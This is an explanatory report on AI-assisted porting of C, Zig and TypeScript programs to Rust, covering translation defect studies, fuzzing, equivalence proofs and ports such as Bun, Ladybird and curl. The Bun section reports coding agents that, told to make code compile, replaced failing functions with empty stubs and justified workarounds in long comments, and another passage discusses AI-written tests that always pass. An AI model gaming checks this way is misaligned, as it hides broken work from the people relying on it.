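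All eleven had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 of the roughly 1,000 translations tested. Of these defects, 93 caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. Most of the rest appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs, which may never come up in normal use but which an attacker would try.

The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of these cases, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that would have revealed the defect. One translated function should have calculated n(2n − 1) but calculated n². For n = 3, the C version returns 15 and the Rust version returns 9. According to the records of VERT, the system that produced the translation, the function passed two separate checks.

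ACTOR's results on the TRACTOR programs had the same problem. Of the 149 translations that Hassnain tested, 36 had defects, and 26 of those had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. More than half of the 26 differed from the C only in how they read numbers. For instance, Rust's usual function for parsing numbers rejects " 12" because of the leading space, while C accepts it. Many users would never notice, but a script that depended on the old behaviour would stop working.

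His2Trans had passed every test on its eight small projects, but Hassnain found six defects in two of them. For example, the Rust version of a function that should add a given number of characters to a piece of text adds all five characters of "hello" when the number given is one.

Hassnain probably missed some defects too. To measure this, Hassnain planted bugs in translations that appeared correct and reran the tests, which caught 91% of the bugs for one translator but only 20% for another. On the other hand, several of the eleven systems date from 2024 and used older models, so the results don't give an error rate for the best translators of late 2026.

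Most of the programs are also tiny. By Schesch and Ernst's count, the programs written specially for TRACTOR's first battery average 31 lines, and those taken from real projects average 65. In the second battery, the real-world examples still average only 524 lines. Programs of this size fit easily into a model's prompt, and few decisions in one part affect code far away. The libgit2 results suggest that success on them is weak evidence of success on a program a hundred times larger.

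Programs written as tests can also be harder than ordinary code, so a translator that does badly on them could still handle ordinary code well. Most of ACTOR's failures were on deliberately difficult examples. One program did all its work inside `assert`, a C debugging feature that compilers usually remove from finished software, so ACTOR produced an empty program and failed the test.

Training data may also inflate scores. SPHINCS+, libgit2 and the Perlin noise library are public, so a model may have learned from their C code or from Rust programs that do the same job. Lincoln Laboratory modified all three projects, which makes simple copying harder, and it keeps some of the smaller programs secret until after an evaluation. But it then publishes the batteries, so later models may train on them. Schesch and Ernst also adjusted ACTOR's prompts using the programs on which they reported its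 scores. The libgit2 test was more independent because DARPA chose the project.

Pass rates also don't measure whether people can maintain the new code. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (February 2026) compared the output of three translators with Rust written by people. None of the translators consistently matched the human translations on every aspect of quality. The human translations had problems too, including code that was hard to read or didn't follow Rust's conventions. TRACTOR's goal of matching a skilled Rust developer is therefore a higher standard than matching human-written Rust in general. ACTOR's score of 4.2 for libgit2 suggests that a translator can come fairly close to that standard on style, at least in the judgment of Lincoln Laboratory's graders, who call a score of 4 "proficient".

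## How can a team tell that the new code behaves like the old?

A team can run both programs on many inputs and compare the results. For small pieces of code, it can instead prove that the two agree on every input. Either way, it first has to decide which of the old program's behaviours the new one must keep.

### What counts as the same behaviour

Few C programs come with a complete specification, so the C code has to serve as one. Equivalence then means the translated program does what the original did on every input that matters.

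Inputs that trigger undefined behaviour are the hardest to judge, because the C standard gives no correct answer for the Rust to match. Hassnain leaves them out, reasoning that any Rust result is consistent with C code that has no defined meaning. Okhravi and colleagues instead define correctness for TRACTOR by the rule that "C means what LLVM does". Under this rule, the correct output is whatever the C program prints on the test machine when compiled with LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. For now, though, their scoring skips known cases of undefined behaviour. The rule suits long-time users who rely on how a program behaves rather than on the C standard. It makes little sense for a buffer overflow, because the Rust would have to reproduce the damage to match the C.

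A team also needs a way to recognise undefined behaviour. Hassnain compiled the C with two compilers and ran it under sanitizers, which check a running program for memory errors and other undefined operations. The C also had to give the same result at three levels of compiler optimisation, because a program that reads uninitialised memory may give different results at different levels. The sanitizers still missed a program that read stale data, and Hassnain excluded it by hand.

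Compiler settings can affect the comparison too. Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, describes how the company Runtime Verification rewrote part of the Linux kernel in Rust and found that the two versions behaved differently when a multiplication overflowed its 32-bit result. Standard C leaves such an overflow undefined, but the kernel's developers compile with an option that makes the number wrap around. The company had compiled the C code without that option, and adding it removed the difference.

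Users may also depend on behaviour that the programmers would call a bug. The maintainers of GIFLIB, a C library for GIF images, warn that "applications beyond counting would break" if anyone redesigned it. Hassnain treats the C code as the standard even where it is wrong, and so counts one change as a defect even though it made the Rust correct. A team may well want to keep such a fix, but it should document the change for users.

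Almost nobody wants the new code to reproduce the old code's memory corruption. Under Wallach's rule of preserving behaviour on good inputs and changing it on bad ones, the Rust could stop with an error, called a panic, where the C wrote outside its memory. But a panic on an input that the C handled correctly is a defect, and in a server it may give an attacker an easy way to shut the service down.

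### Existing tests and mixed builds

The easiest evidence to get is the project's own test suite, but tests written for C often check less than they seem to. One AI system translated `head`, which prints the start of a file. The Rust version lost 4,095 bytes of a file used in its own acceptance test, but the test still passed because it sent the output to a Linux device that rejects everything written to it. Another system's version of the compression program bzip2 put 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file, so the ordinary bzip2 couldn't open them. That system's check missed the mistake because it first ran a recovery tool on the files, and the recovered data was fine. Hassnain found both mistakes by comparing everything a user could observe, including exit codes and written files.

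Tests also lose value as evidence once the translator has seen them. Stenberg says that in the curl rewrites, the AI only has to convert the C to Rust and then "polish until the tests work". In Hassnain's survey, 25 translators run the translated code on inputs while repairing it, but only six of them report results on inputs that the repair never used. A team can avoid this problem by withholding some tests from the translator.

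Testing a build that is part C and part Rust, as IDEAS does after each step, helps a team locate mistakes and measure progress before the translation is finished. But it reveals only the mistakes that the tests can detect. The translator SACTOR ran whole-program tests through the C interface, and Hassnain examined 34 translations that had passed and found defects in five.

Comparing single functions directly can reach code that whole-program tests barely touch. A team has to give both versions of a function the same input, which is difficult when the two languages store it differently. An encryption key, for example, may be an object whose contents the library hides, so a test can't copy it field by field. *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for translations from Go to Rust. Its system has a model write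 converters that use only the libraries' public functions and pass each value through a neutral format. The system accepts the converters only if values sent from Go to Rust and back return unchanged. It then runs both versions on inputs from the project's unit tests.

On six Go projects, an average of about 96% of translations compiled and gave matching results, roughly twice the rate without this method. The result covers only the unit-test inputs, but the method should also help with C libraries that hide their data.

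A test of one function in isolation can also miss what that function passes to the rest of the program. Hassnain gives an example from libcsv, a library that reads tables stored as text. With one option set, the C version distinguishes an empty field from one containing an empty pair of quotation marks, but the Rust version reports both the same way. The translator's check replaced the function that receives the fields with a dummy, so it couldn't have detected the difference.

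### Tests written by AI

Many C projects have few tests, or tests that are hard to run against Rust. Arvinte and Cornelius asked Claude Mythos Preview to write new tests for 68 C libraries from TRACTOR's second battery. The model worked on each library in a separate container, where it could read and edit files and run commands. It was asked to write tests that exercise every branch in the code, meaning every outcome of each decision such as an `if`. The tests could call only the library's public functions and had to avoid undefined behaviour.

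The tests covered a median of 91% of branches, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. The mean was $13.20, so a few libraries cost much more than the rest. Two libraries had low coverage because their public functions can't reach the rest of the code. The model usually stopped after writing two batches of tests. But none of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines, and Arvinte and Cornelius expect that much larger ones would need a reliable way to divide the work.

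Tests can cover every branch and still miss a wrong answer. One example is the translated function that calculates n² instead of n(2n − 1). The C version has no branches, so a single test with n = 1 covers all of it, and both versions return 1. With n = 2, the C version returns 6 and the Rust version returns 4.

A model can also write tests that always pass. Arvinte and Cornelius see this danger in IDEAS's tests of data converters. In the coverage experiment, the model had only the C code, so it couldn't adapt its tests to a faulty translation. It could still have written tests that call a function and ignore the result, which would raise coverage just as much. But the tests were as useful to IDEAS as expert-written ones, so many of them must have checked results.

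People make the same mistake. VERT, the system that accepted the n² function, has a fuzzing command that only replays saved inputs, and only two of its 506 programs come with saved inputs. Its formal verification tool had passed 21 translations that Hassnain found to be faulty, and in all 21 cases the released code never reached the line that compares the two results.

Planting bugs, as Hassnain did, is a good way to detect empty tests. Each bug changes one detail, for example by replacing a plus with a minus or raising a constant by one. If the tests still pass, they are too weak to protect that part of the program. In the command-line tools where Hassnain's own tests caught only 20% of the planted bugs, about two thirds of the misses that might have mattered were in code the tests never ran. Of the 34 translators surveyed, only the one described in *Heimdall* (2026) had a check that its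 developers had tested on translations they knew to be wrong.

### Differential fuzzing and Google's GIF library

Tests usually contain inputs that a person or model thought of. Differential fuzzing runs the C version and the new version on the same large set of generated inputs and compares their behavior. Nobody has to work out the right answers, because the C version's behavior is used as the expected result.

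Google used this method to replace GIFLIB, and its *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the AI-assisted rewrite as a way to mitigate memory flaws. 何 (2026) reports in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (SUN MEDIA, Taiwan) that engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils gave Gemini the library's roughly 3,000 lines of C and asked it to rewrite them in Rust. The engineers kept the library's original symbol definitions so that the Rust would stay compatible with existing C code.

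Gemini's first version needed human corrections because it contained mistakes about which code owns the memory behind a pointer and how long that memory remains valid. This was especially true at the foreign function interface (FFI), where human review matters most because the compiler can't check it. The engineers then compared the Rust with the original code and had Gemini repair the Rust over several rounds.

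One team decoded more than 30 million real GIF files with both the old and new code to check that the images matched bit for bit. If n files chosen at random produce no mismatch, the true rate of mismatches is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 30 million files, that limit is about one in 10 million. This is strong evidence about the GIFs people use, but weak evidence about files that an attacker has designed to break the decoder.

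Fuzzing tests the decoder on more unusual files. Google's fuzzer completed 200 million rounds in six days and found two faults in the original C. One was an edge case in the code that decompresses the image, and the other was a write outside the program's memory, which an earlier patch to GIFLIB had introduced. Outside researchers later reported the second flaw as CVE-2026-26740, but it didn't affect Google's production systems because they were already running the Rust version.

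The Rust version runs about as fast as the C. Google also removed the sandboxes in which it used to decode images, which shortened the longest delays. Removing them makes the human review more important, because a sandbox might have contained the damage from a mistake in the remaining unsafe code. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations still need human oversight. The article doesn't report how many mistakes the engineers corrected or how long they spent, so it's hard to estimate how much work the same care would take another team.

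When a fuzzer finds a difference, somebody has to decide which program is wrong. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes rewriting a C package for medical signals in seven languages, which made this decision unusually easy. If only some of the new versions differed from the C, those versions were wrong. If all seven agreed with one another and differed from the C, the fault was in the C, which had read freed or uninitialised memory or let a number overflow. The developers chose a result for each of these cases, documented it and added the case to their tests. A team could have an AI model produce several translations to compare in the same way, though the translations might all contain the same errors.

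A fuzzer can only find differences on the inputs it generates. One AI system's translation of the Zopfli compressor reportedly passed a million random inputs, each at least ten characters long. Hassnain tried an empty input and found that the Rust version produces nothing, while the C version writes a final block of data. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025) describes one remedy, in which one AI agent translates while another keeps rewriting the fuzzer to look for new kinds of mismatch.

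Reading the code can reveal problems that fuzzing misses. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that over six months, an AI system at Google found 45 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and a fuzzer found 37. Only 25% of the bugs overlapped, although dedicated experiments put the potential overlap at about 60%. Groß was looking for vulnerabilities rather than translation mistakes, but a team could reasonably use both methods on a rewrite. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) acknowledges that a fuzzing run without mismatches is still only weak evidence of equivalence.

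### Proving that two programs agree

Symbolic execution covers many inputs at once by running a function on a symbol that stands for any number, rather than on a specific number such as 7. The tool works out the result for each path through the code. *RustAssure* (2025) does this for the C and Rust versions of a function and looks for differences between the results. Each extra pass through a loop creates another path, so such tools often stop after a fixed number of passes.

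*Heimdall* requires a symbolic proof of equivalence before accepting a translation. It translates eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel. These programs suit the method well because they are usually small and the kernel normally rejects any program it can't show will finish.

Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, prove agreement without limiting how long the programs run. Their tool, R2C2, shows that the Rust refines the C, which means that anything the Rust program can do is something the C program could also have done. If Beh(P) is the set of possible behaviours of a program P, the claim is

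Beh(Rust) ⊆ Beh(C)

If an input triggers undefined behaviour in the C program, the program may do anything, so the right-hand side includes every possible behaviour and any Rust result is acceptable. This agrees with Hassnain's rule.

The existing mathematical definitions of C and Rust don't describe behaviour in the same terms. R2C2 therefore compiles both programs into LLVM's intermediate language, which has its own definition. R2C2 also has to relate data that the two programs store differently. For example, one C function copies an array, sorts the copy and looks for two equal neighbours. The Rust version uses a `Vec`, which stores the list's address, length and capacity. R2C2 treats the array and the `Vec` as the same abstract list of numbers. The proof assumes that both programs start with the same list, then shows that their lists still match after sorting and that the two loops reach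 the same answer.

AI agents write the program-specific part of each proof, and the Rocq proof assistant checks it, so an agent can't get a false proof accepted. Kim and colleagues tried R2C2 on AI translations of 519 small C programs. It proved 486 correct, left 30 undecided, and found three wrong, with counterexamples that neither VERT nor RustAssure finds. With the model gpt-6.1-sol, each translation took an average of 23 minutes and cost $2.91.

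This is remarkably little work for a proof that covers every input, but the method handles only programs with a single public function. GIFLIB has many, and they share data. Kim and colleagues also tried R2C2 on QOI, a small image compression library, to show how it can handle file operations. The proofs also rely on assumptions about library functions, such as that both sorting functions really sort. The comparison tool that Galois is building for TRACTOR relies on a closely related definition of LLVM's language.

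### Proving that the Rust is safe

Klaus and colleagues at Runtime Verification combined fuzzing with a proof of safety. They chose the Linux code that reads USB camera descriptors, which list the video formats a camera offers. The code has had two known memory flaws, sixteen years apart, and attackers used the later one, CVE-2024-53104, to help unlock phones.

The code goes through the camera's data twice, first to count the entries and set aside memory for them, and then to write them. In CVE-2024-53104, the second pass wrote more entries than the first had counted. The team copied this C out of the kernel unchanged, because a simplified version with an oversized buffer would have hidden the flaw. With help from language models, they wrote a safe Rust version with the same interface and marked everywhere it differed from the C.

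After the team had fixed one translation mistake, 54,019 fuzzer runs found no differences between the C and Rust versions. To check that the fuzzer could catch the old counting mistake, the team put it back into both versions. On the same input, the C version wrote outside its memory and the Rust version panicked.

The team then used two tools, Charon and Aeneas, to convert the Rust into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved that on every input the parser returns normally, stops with a controlled failure or runs forever, but never has undefined behaviour. Rust's rules already guarantee much of this. The team also wants to prove that the parser never panics on well-formed input. They have proved the most important part, that the first pass never counts fewer entries than the second writes, but still need four smaller results for the full proof. An AI prover had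 refuted their first version of the counting statement by finding a total that could overflow.

These proofs are about safety and don't involve the C version. A parser that ignored the camera and always returned an empty list would also be safe on every input. The claim that the Rust behaves like the C is based on the fuzzer runs.

Two versions of a program can behave the same and both be wrong. Here, the C and Rust versions both calculate the size of a video frame by multiplying the bits per pixel by the width and height, then dividing by eight. For a picture of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels with 32 bits each, the product is exactly 2³², which wraps around to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the program records a size of zero instead of about 537 million bytes. The fuzzer reported no difference because both versions gave the same result. The team found the mistake when they looked at the number itself,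 and learned that somebody else had reported it ten days earlier.

Safe Rust also relies on the unsafe code in its standard library. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes an effort to check the library's roughly 34,000 functions. An automatic tool generated 16,748 proof tasks, of which 11,970 succeeded. The gaps matter because Microsoft researchers have found memory flaws in the library, including some that safe code can trigger, according to *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026).

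### What would persuade a maintainer to retire the C

For a parser or an image decoder, Google's approach seems a reasonable standard: a large collection of real files, days of fuzzing, and human review of the code at the FFI. The team should compile the C code with the same settings as its users, and plant some bugs to check that the comparison catches them. It should also list every intended difference. For a small function in which one wrong bit would be serious, a proof of equivalence may now take little enough work to ask for as well.

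Hassnain adds that developers should release exactly the code that passed the check. One system published 20 files that its log listed as rejected, and six of them were faulty.

Google could make this decision for its own systems, where it has files to test with and engineers to deal with any mistakes, while GIFLIB's maintainers have never seen many of the programs that use their library. They describe their code as mature and needing only occasional small fixes, so they have less reason to take a risk. But they ask for better regression tests, and the test cases from a rewrite could help them even if they never adopt the Rust version.

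A maintainer also has to consider who will look after the new version. Stenberg argues that writing code once was never the hard part, and that curl is the product of many decisions and years of user feedback. Even with evidence that a rewrite preserves the results of that work, the project still needs people who understand the Rust code well enough to fix it later.

After the side-by-side trial that CISA and its partners suggest, a team can retire the C code from production but keep it in the test system, and continue comparing the two versions whenever someone changes the Rust.

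## What happened when real projects moved to Rust?

By late 2026, developers had used AI to port several large programs to Rust within weeks, and people were using some of the results every day. But few of those programs were originally written in C. Google's GIF library was, but it is small. AI has also produced Rust versions of larger C programs, including curl, but these are forks and clones made by outsiders, and the original projects still ship C.

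### Ladybird's JavaScript engine

Ladybird is a new open-source browser written mostly in C++. Its developers rejected Rust in 2024 because web standards assume an object-oriented style, with deep hierarchies of types that inherit from one another, and Rust handles that style poorly. They tried Swift, but it never worked well enough alongside C++ and had limited support outside Apple's platforms. In February 2026 the project's founder announced that parts of the browser would move to Rust (Kling, 2026, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*).

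Kling started with the front end of the JavaScript engine, which reads a script and compiles it into bytecode, the instructions that the rest of the engine runs. The front end is fairly self-contained and reads scripts from any website the user visits, so it is the sort of code Wallach would rewrite first. Kling used the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, steering them with hundreds of small prompts, and decided what to port, in what order and what the Rust should look like. Kling then had different models look for mistakes. The port came to about 25,000 lines of Rust and took two weeks. Kling thinks it would have taken months by hand.

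The Rust version had to produce the same output as the C++ version, byte for byte. This standard is strict but easy to check, because a program can compare the two compilers' output. Kling found no regressions in the 52,898 tests of test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep and compared their output for every script. Simon Willison's *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (2026), a short commentary on the port, credits the test suite and the trusted older version with making the port much less risky.

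To match the C++ output, the Rust code copies details such as how the C++ compiler assigns registers. Kling admits that the Rust code isn't idiomatic and plans to simplify it once the team is ready to retire the C++ version. The team is still developing the engine in C++ and treats porting as a long-running side project, with the core developers choosing what to port next. Most of the browser can therefore still have memory flaws.

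### Bun

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a browser and gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner created it in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Managing memory was especially hard in Bun because JavaScript's garbage collector handles some of its data and the programmer handles the rest. Bugs fixed in the last Zig version included several use-after-free bugs and an out-of-bounds write. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner writes that the team could have kept fixing such bugs one at a time forever, but wanted to stop them from recurring.

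Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Zig code, like C code, doesn't state how long data has to stay valid, so AI agents then worked this out for every field of every data structure and recorded the answers in a table for other agents to use.

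Up to 64 agents then translated 1,448 files, keeping as close to the Zig as they could. Two more agents reviewed each change. They saw only the new code and were told to assume it was wrong. One reviewer found that the program would free a block of memory while a C library was still using it.

The first complete translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents then set about fixing. Told to make everything compile, some agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stubs. Others wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner generally changed the instructions and ran the agents again instead of correcting such code by hand.

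They ported Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, to Rust in 11 days. Sumner merged the Rust version on 14 May 2026, after it had passed Bun's whole test suite on six platforms. On Linux, the suite included more than 60,000 tests and nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they ran on the new version without changes. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

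By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions that the tests had missed, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code called a function inside an assertion, a check meant to catch programming mistakes. Rust removes the equivalent assertion from finished builds, so the function ran only in debug builds. ACTOR made a similar mistake with C's `assert`.

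Another regression shows how the port made Bun safer. The Zig code had an off-by-one error in a list of file names, and the agents copied it. They also set the size of the list's blocks far too low, so large projects began to reach the faulty line. Rust's bounds check made the program crash there. On macOS and Linux, where Bun's Zig builds had no bounds checks, the same mistake would have written past the end of the list and corrupted memory. Turning on Zig's optional checks would also have caused a crash instead.

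Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, questions in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) whether Bun's tests are enough to validate a million lines of unreviewed Rust, since the same tests missed all those bugs in the Zig version. He attributes the bugs to careless engineering and thinks the team could have removed them by putting in the time.

Kelley is right that passing the tests doesn't make the Rust correct, but a port only needs to behave like the original, and tests that miss old bugs can still catch most new differences. "Unreviewed" is also too strong, since AI agents reviewed every change and Sumner read a good deal of the code alongside the Zig. Still, the 19 regressions show that the tests and review together missed some mistakes. Neither man is neutral, since Sumner works for the company that sells the model and Kelley's relations with Bun had soured long before the port. They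 even disagree about whether the team was fuzzing the Zig version.

Getting from merged code to a stable release took much longer than the translation. Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, and Sumner reports that startup became 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise hardly anyone noticed. Ordinary users got a stable version on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, with *Bun 1.4* (2026), by Jarred, Ciro and colleagues. Shortly before that, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen complained about repeatedly missed release dates, the longest gap between stable versions since 2022, and more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes waiting for a decision). Some of the delay came from new features. The team still maintains the Rust version, and Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026), released in October, fixed another 166 issues, including ordinary compatibility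 problems.

It is too early to say how much more secure Bun has become. Sumner says the first Rust version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, but they range from crashes and memory leaks to help text in the wrong colour. About 4% of the Rust is in unsafe blocks. A better measure would be the number of new memory flaws people find over the next year or two, which Google has counted for Android.

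### Ubuntu and Microsoft

Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has replaced the GNU core utilities, basic commands such as `ls` and `cp`, with Rust versions from the uutils project. It completed the change in version 26.10, after an outside audit had found flaws that Rust doesn't prevent. *Rewriting in Rust* (Maćkowski and Grzelak, 2026) classes uutils as a drop-in replacement, meant to behave exactly like the original so that nothing else on the system has to change. Volunteers started uutils years before AI models could translate whole programs. Its adoption shows that an operating system can replace old, central C programs with Rust ones, but provides little evidence about AI translation.

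Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is more cautious about AI. It is paying half the cost of a three-year PhD project at the University of Bristol to translate C programs of hundreds of thousands of lines into Rust. The project uses language models to translate the code, then validates the translation with fuzzing and equivalence checks. The test cases are AppArmor, which restricts what programs may do, and snap-confine, which isolates applications from the rest of the system. A mistake in either could remove a protection that users never see. Canonical has no plans to ship the results soon, according to Rudra (2026), *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation*.

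Microsoft has had Rust in Windows for several years. Its engineers rewrote DirectWriteCore, which draws text, in Rust in about six months, and Windows also ships Rust code for part of its older graphics system. The consultancy SoftwareSeni puts DirectWriteCore at 154,000 lines of C++, but that number doesn't come directly from Microsoft. Both rewrites predate today's coding agents. As is usual at large companies, Microsoft replaced one component at a time and connected it to the remaining C++ through a foreign function interface (FFI).

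In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a Microsoft engineer, posted a job advertisement with the goal of eliminating every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030 with the help of AI, at a rate of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". After four days of excited coverage, Hunt added a correction saying that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI. Hunt's team was researching tools for translating code between languages, and Rust was not necessarily the final target language. Arie van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* reproduces both texts.

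Five months later, Bun's port beat Hunt's target rate of a million lines per engineer per month, at least up to the merge. Van Deursen, a software engineering researcher, estimates that Microsoft has a billion lines of C and C++. At Hunt's rate, about 20 engineers, a tiny team for Microsoft, could translate all of it in four years. But that estimate covers only translation, and Van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI can modernise a huge system in months.

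Van Deursen advises organisations to first untangle the system so that they can replace one component at a time, and to make the code more uniform. They also need thorough automated tests, a way to run the old and new versions in parallel, and people who understand what the system is supposed to do, because somebody has to interpret every difference between the two versions. This preparation takes substantial work before translation begins.

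### Ports that began in a memory-safe language

GitHub's port of its Copilot runtime to Rust, one of the most celebrated ports of 2026, had little to do with memory safety, because the original was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe. The runtime runs the company's AI coding agents, manages their tools and sends their requests to models. Between spring and September, Stephen Toub and a team of agents moved it to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, using roughly $120,000 worth of AI tokens, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026).

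GitHub moved Copilot's runtime from TypeScript to Rust and advertised the port as the work of one engineer and a team of AI agents. Jovanović considers that true only in a narrow sense, since colleagues built connections to other software and reviewed the changes. No human read all of the Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes how Rust replaced the TypeScript piece by piece in 128 pull requests while GitHub kept releasing new versions. By late August, Copilot's command-line program ran on the Rust runtime, though its terminal interface remained in TypeScript (GitHub, 2026).

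The gain was in speed. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times faster as a separate program and 6 to 21 times faster inside the program using it. Any security gain would be indirect. Relying less on Node.js, which ran the old TypeScript and contains a lot of C++, may help a little.

Other examples are similar. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft moved the runtime of another product, Copilot Cowork, from Python to Rust while customers were using it. Anthropic reports that Mike Krieger used hundreds of agents to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. That port could hardly have removed memory flaws, because Python and TypeScript are both memory-safe.

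These projects are good evidence that AI can port large programs at a price companies will pay. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub argues that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before AI agents. But the projects avoided much of what makes C difficult to translate. TypeScript programs have no raw pointers and never free memory by hand, so a translator starting from TypeScript doesn't have to work out what an untyped pointer refers to or whether an address is still valid.

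### A C parser and two copies of curl

ast-grep, a tool for searching code, depends on Tree-sitter, a C program that parses source code in many languages. ast-grep's developer had wanted to rewrite Tree-sitter for years, but considered the job far too large for one person until other AI-assisted rewrites began to appear. The developer then had ChatGPT translate Tree-sitter's core into Rust, using the existing tests to check that it still behaved like the C version.

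After several rounds of simplification and optimisation, the Rust core parsed code about 30% faster and reduced ast-grep's own processor time by 22%, but ast-grep needed 30% more memory. The core can't fully replace Tree-sitter because the developer dropped some features, including one that lets text editors update their analysis after each edit without starting again. The Rust code also needs many raw pointers and unsafe blocks to stay compatible with existing parsers, so reviewers looking for code that could corrupt memory would still have plenty to examine.

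curl is a harder case because it is so widely used, and its lead developer doesn't want a rewrite. Two groups of outsiders made Rust versions anyway. The first, urlx, appeared in March 2026, when its creator called it "an agent-made Rust replacement for curl/libcurl" in *Urlx* (2026), by jawiggins. Its documentation describes urlx as a reimplementation from scratch with no unsafe code outside the FFI. It passes 1,300 of curl's own tests, which is fewer than curl has.

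The second appeared in November under the original's name, curl. By Stenberg's count, its agents had turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. Its developers put the cost at $8,600.

In those three weeks, the original project merged more than 300 commits (sets of changes) that fixed over 200 bugs, including a few vulnerabilities. The Rust version had none of these fixes when it came out. Stenberg expects another 200 fixes in the following month and asks whether the clones will keep up. In his view, people choose curl because a community of users and developers has improved it for decades without breaking the programs that depend on it. A copy of the code includes the work done so far but not the community that will continue it.

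Stenberg also thinks the feat is weaker evidence of AI's ability than it seems. The models had trained on curl's code for years, the documentation is excellent, and hundreds of open-source programs show how to use the library. The agents can also check their work against thousands of tests. They would have much less help with a program that only one company has seen.

Stenberg grants that AI can keep a translation up to date, since the original averages only about 11 commits a day and the clones could convert them as they arrive. At the stated price, even repeating the entire translation every month would cost about $103,000 a year, and translating only the changes should cost far less.

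When a change fixes a vulnerability, speed matters more than money, because a published fix shows attackers the flaw. By Stenberg's count, a Rust curl would have shared most of curl's vulnerabilities in 2026. The clone's users would be exposed to each one until someone translated, tested and released the fix, but they would avoid most of the memory flaws. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how quickly and reliably the clone's developers work, and neither group of clone developers has had time to build a record.

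There is also evidence that old and new versions can be kept in sync when the same people maintain both. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) quotes Toub as saying that the rest of the Copilot team kept greatly expanding the runtime during the port. Ladybird's developers can run the C++ and Rust front ends side by side and see immediately where they differ. An outside team has no say in the original project's changes and has to discover each one after it is made.

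If the original maintainers adopt the translation, as Bun's did, nobody has to maintain two matching versions for long. Bun's users got the Rust version under the same name from the same team, which still promised future fixes. Stenberg's argument about maintenance is strong against rival copies of curl but much weaker against a port like this. It would still apply if the maintainers couldn't work with the new code. Stenberg doesn't want to try such a port and prefers constant small improvements, writing, "I don't believe in rewrites into any language."

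### What the successful ports have in common

| AI-assisted port | Original code | Time to first complete version | Main check | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird's JavaScript front end | C++ | 2 weeks | Identical output from both versions | Added to the project in February, with C++ development continuing |
| Bun | 535,000 lines of Zig | 11 days | Existing tests and AI review | Stable release since August |
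| Copilot runtime | TypeScript | 14.5 weeks | Existing end-to-end tests | In use |
| Tree-sitter core | C | Not stated | Existing tests | Fork with fewer features |
| Second curl rewrite | 185,000 lines of C | Just over 3 weeks | curl's tests | Separate project, not adopted by curl |

All five projects had a large set of tests before porting began. The tests checked the program from the outside, so they worked whatever language it was written in. Tests that call individual C functions would have needed translating too, and a mistake in the translation could have hidden a mistake in the program.

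The three ports that the original projects adopted also each had an experienced developer in charge who could tell when an agent was going wrong. Kling and Sumner had founded their projects, and Toub had help from the team that built the runtime. Such expertise probably matters as much as the choice of model. Someone without it might not have noticed that an agent had made a function compile by emptying it.

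Migration is easier when the code has self-contained parts, but a team can manage without them. Ladybird's front end has a clear boundary, and the Copilot port proceeded piece by piece. Maćkowski and Grzelak recommend this gradual approach in almost every case. Sumner ported all of Bun at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to join the two languages, and that code tends to remain after it is no longer needed. The drawback was that no part of the program worked until nearly all of it did. Agents shortened that period to days, so the old advice against rewriting everything at once may matter less for programs with tests as good as Bun's.

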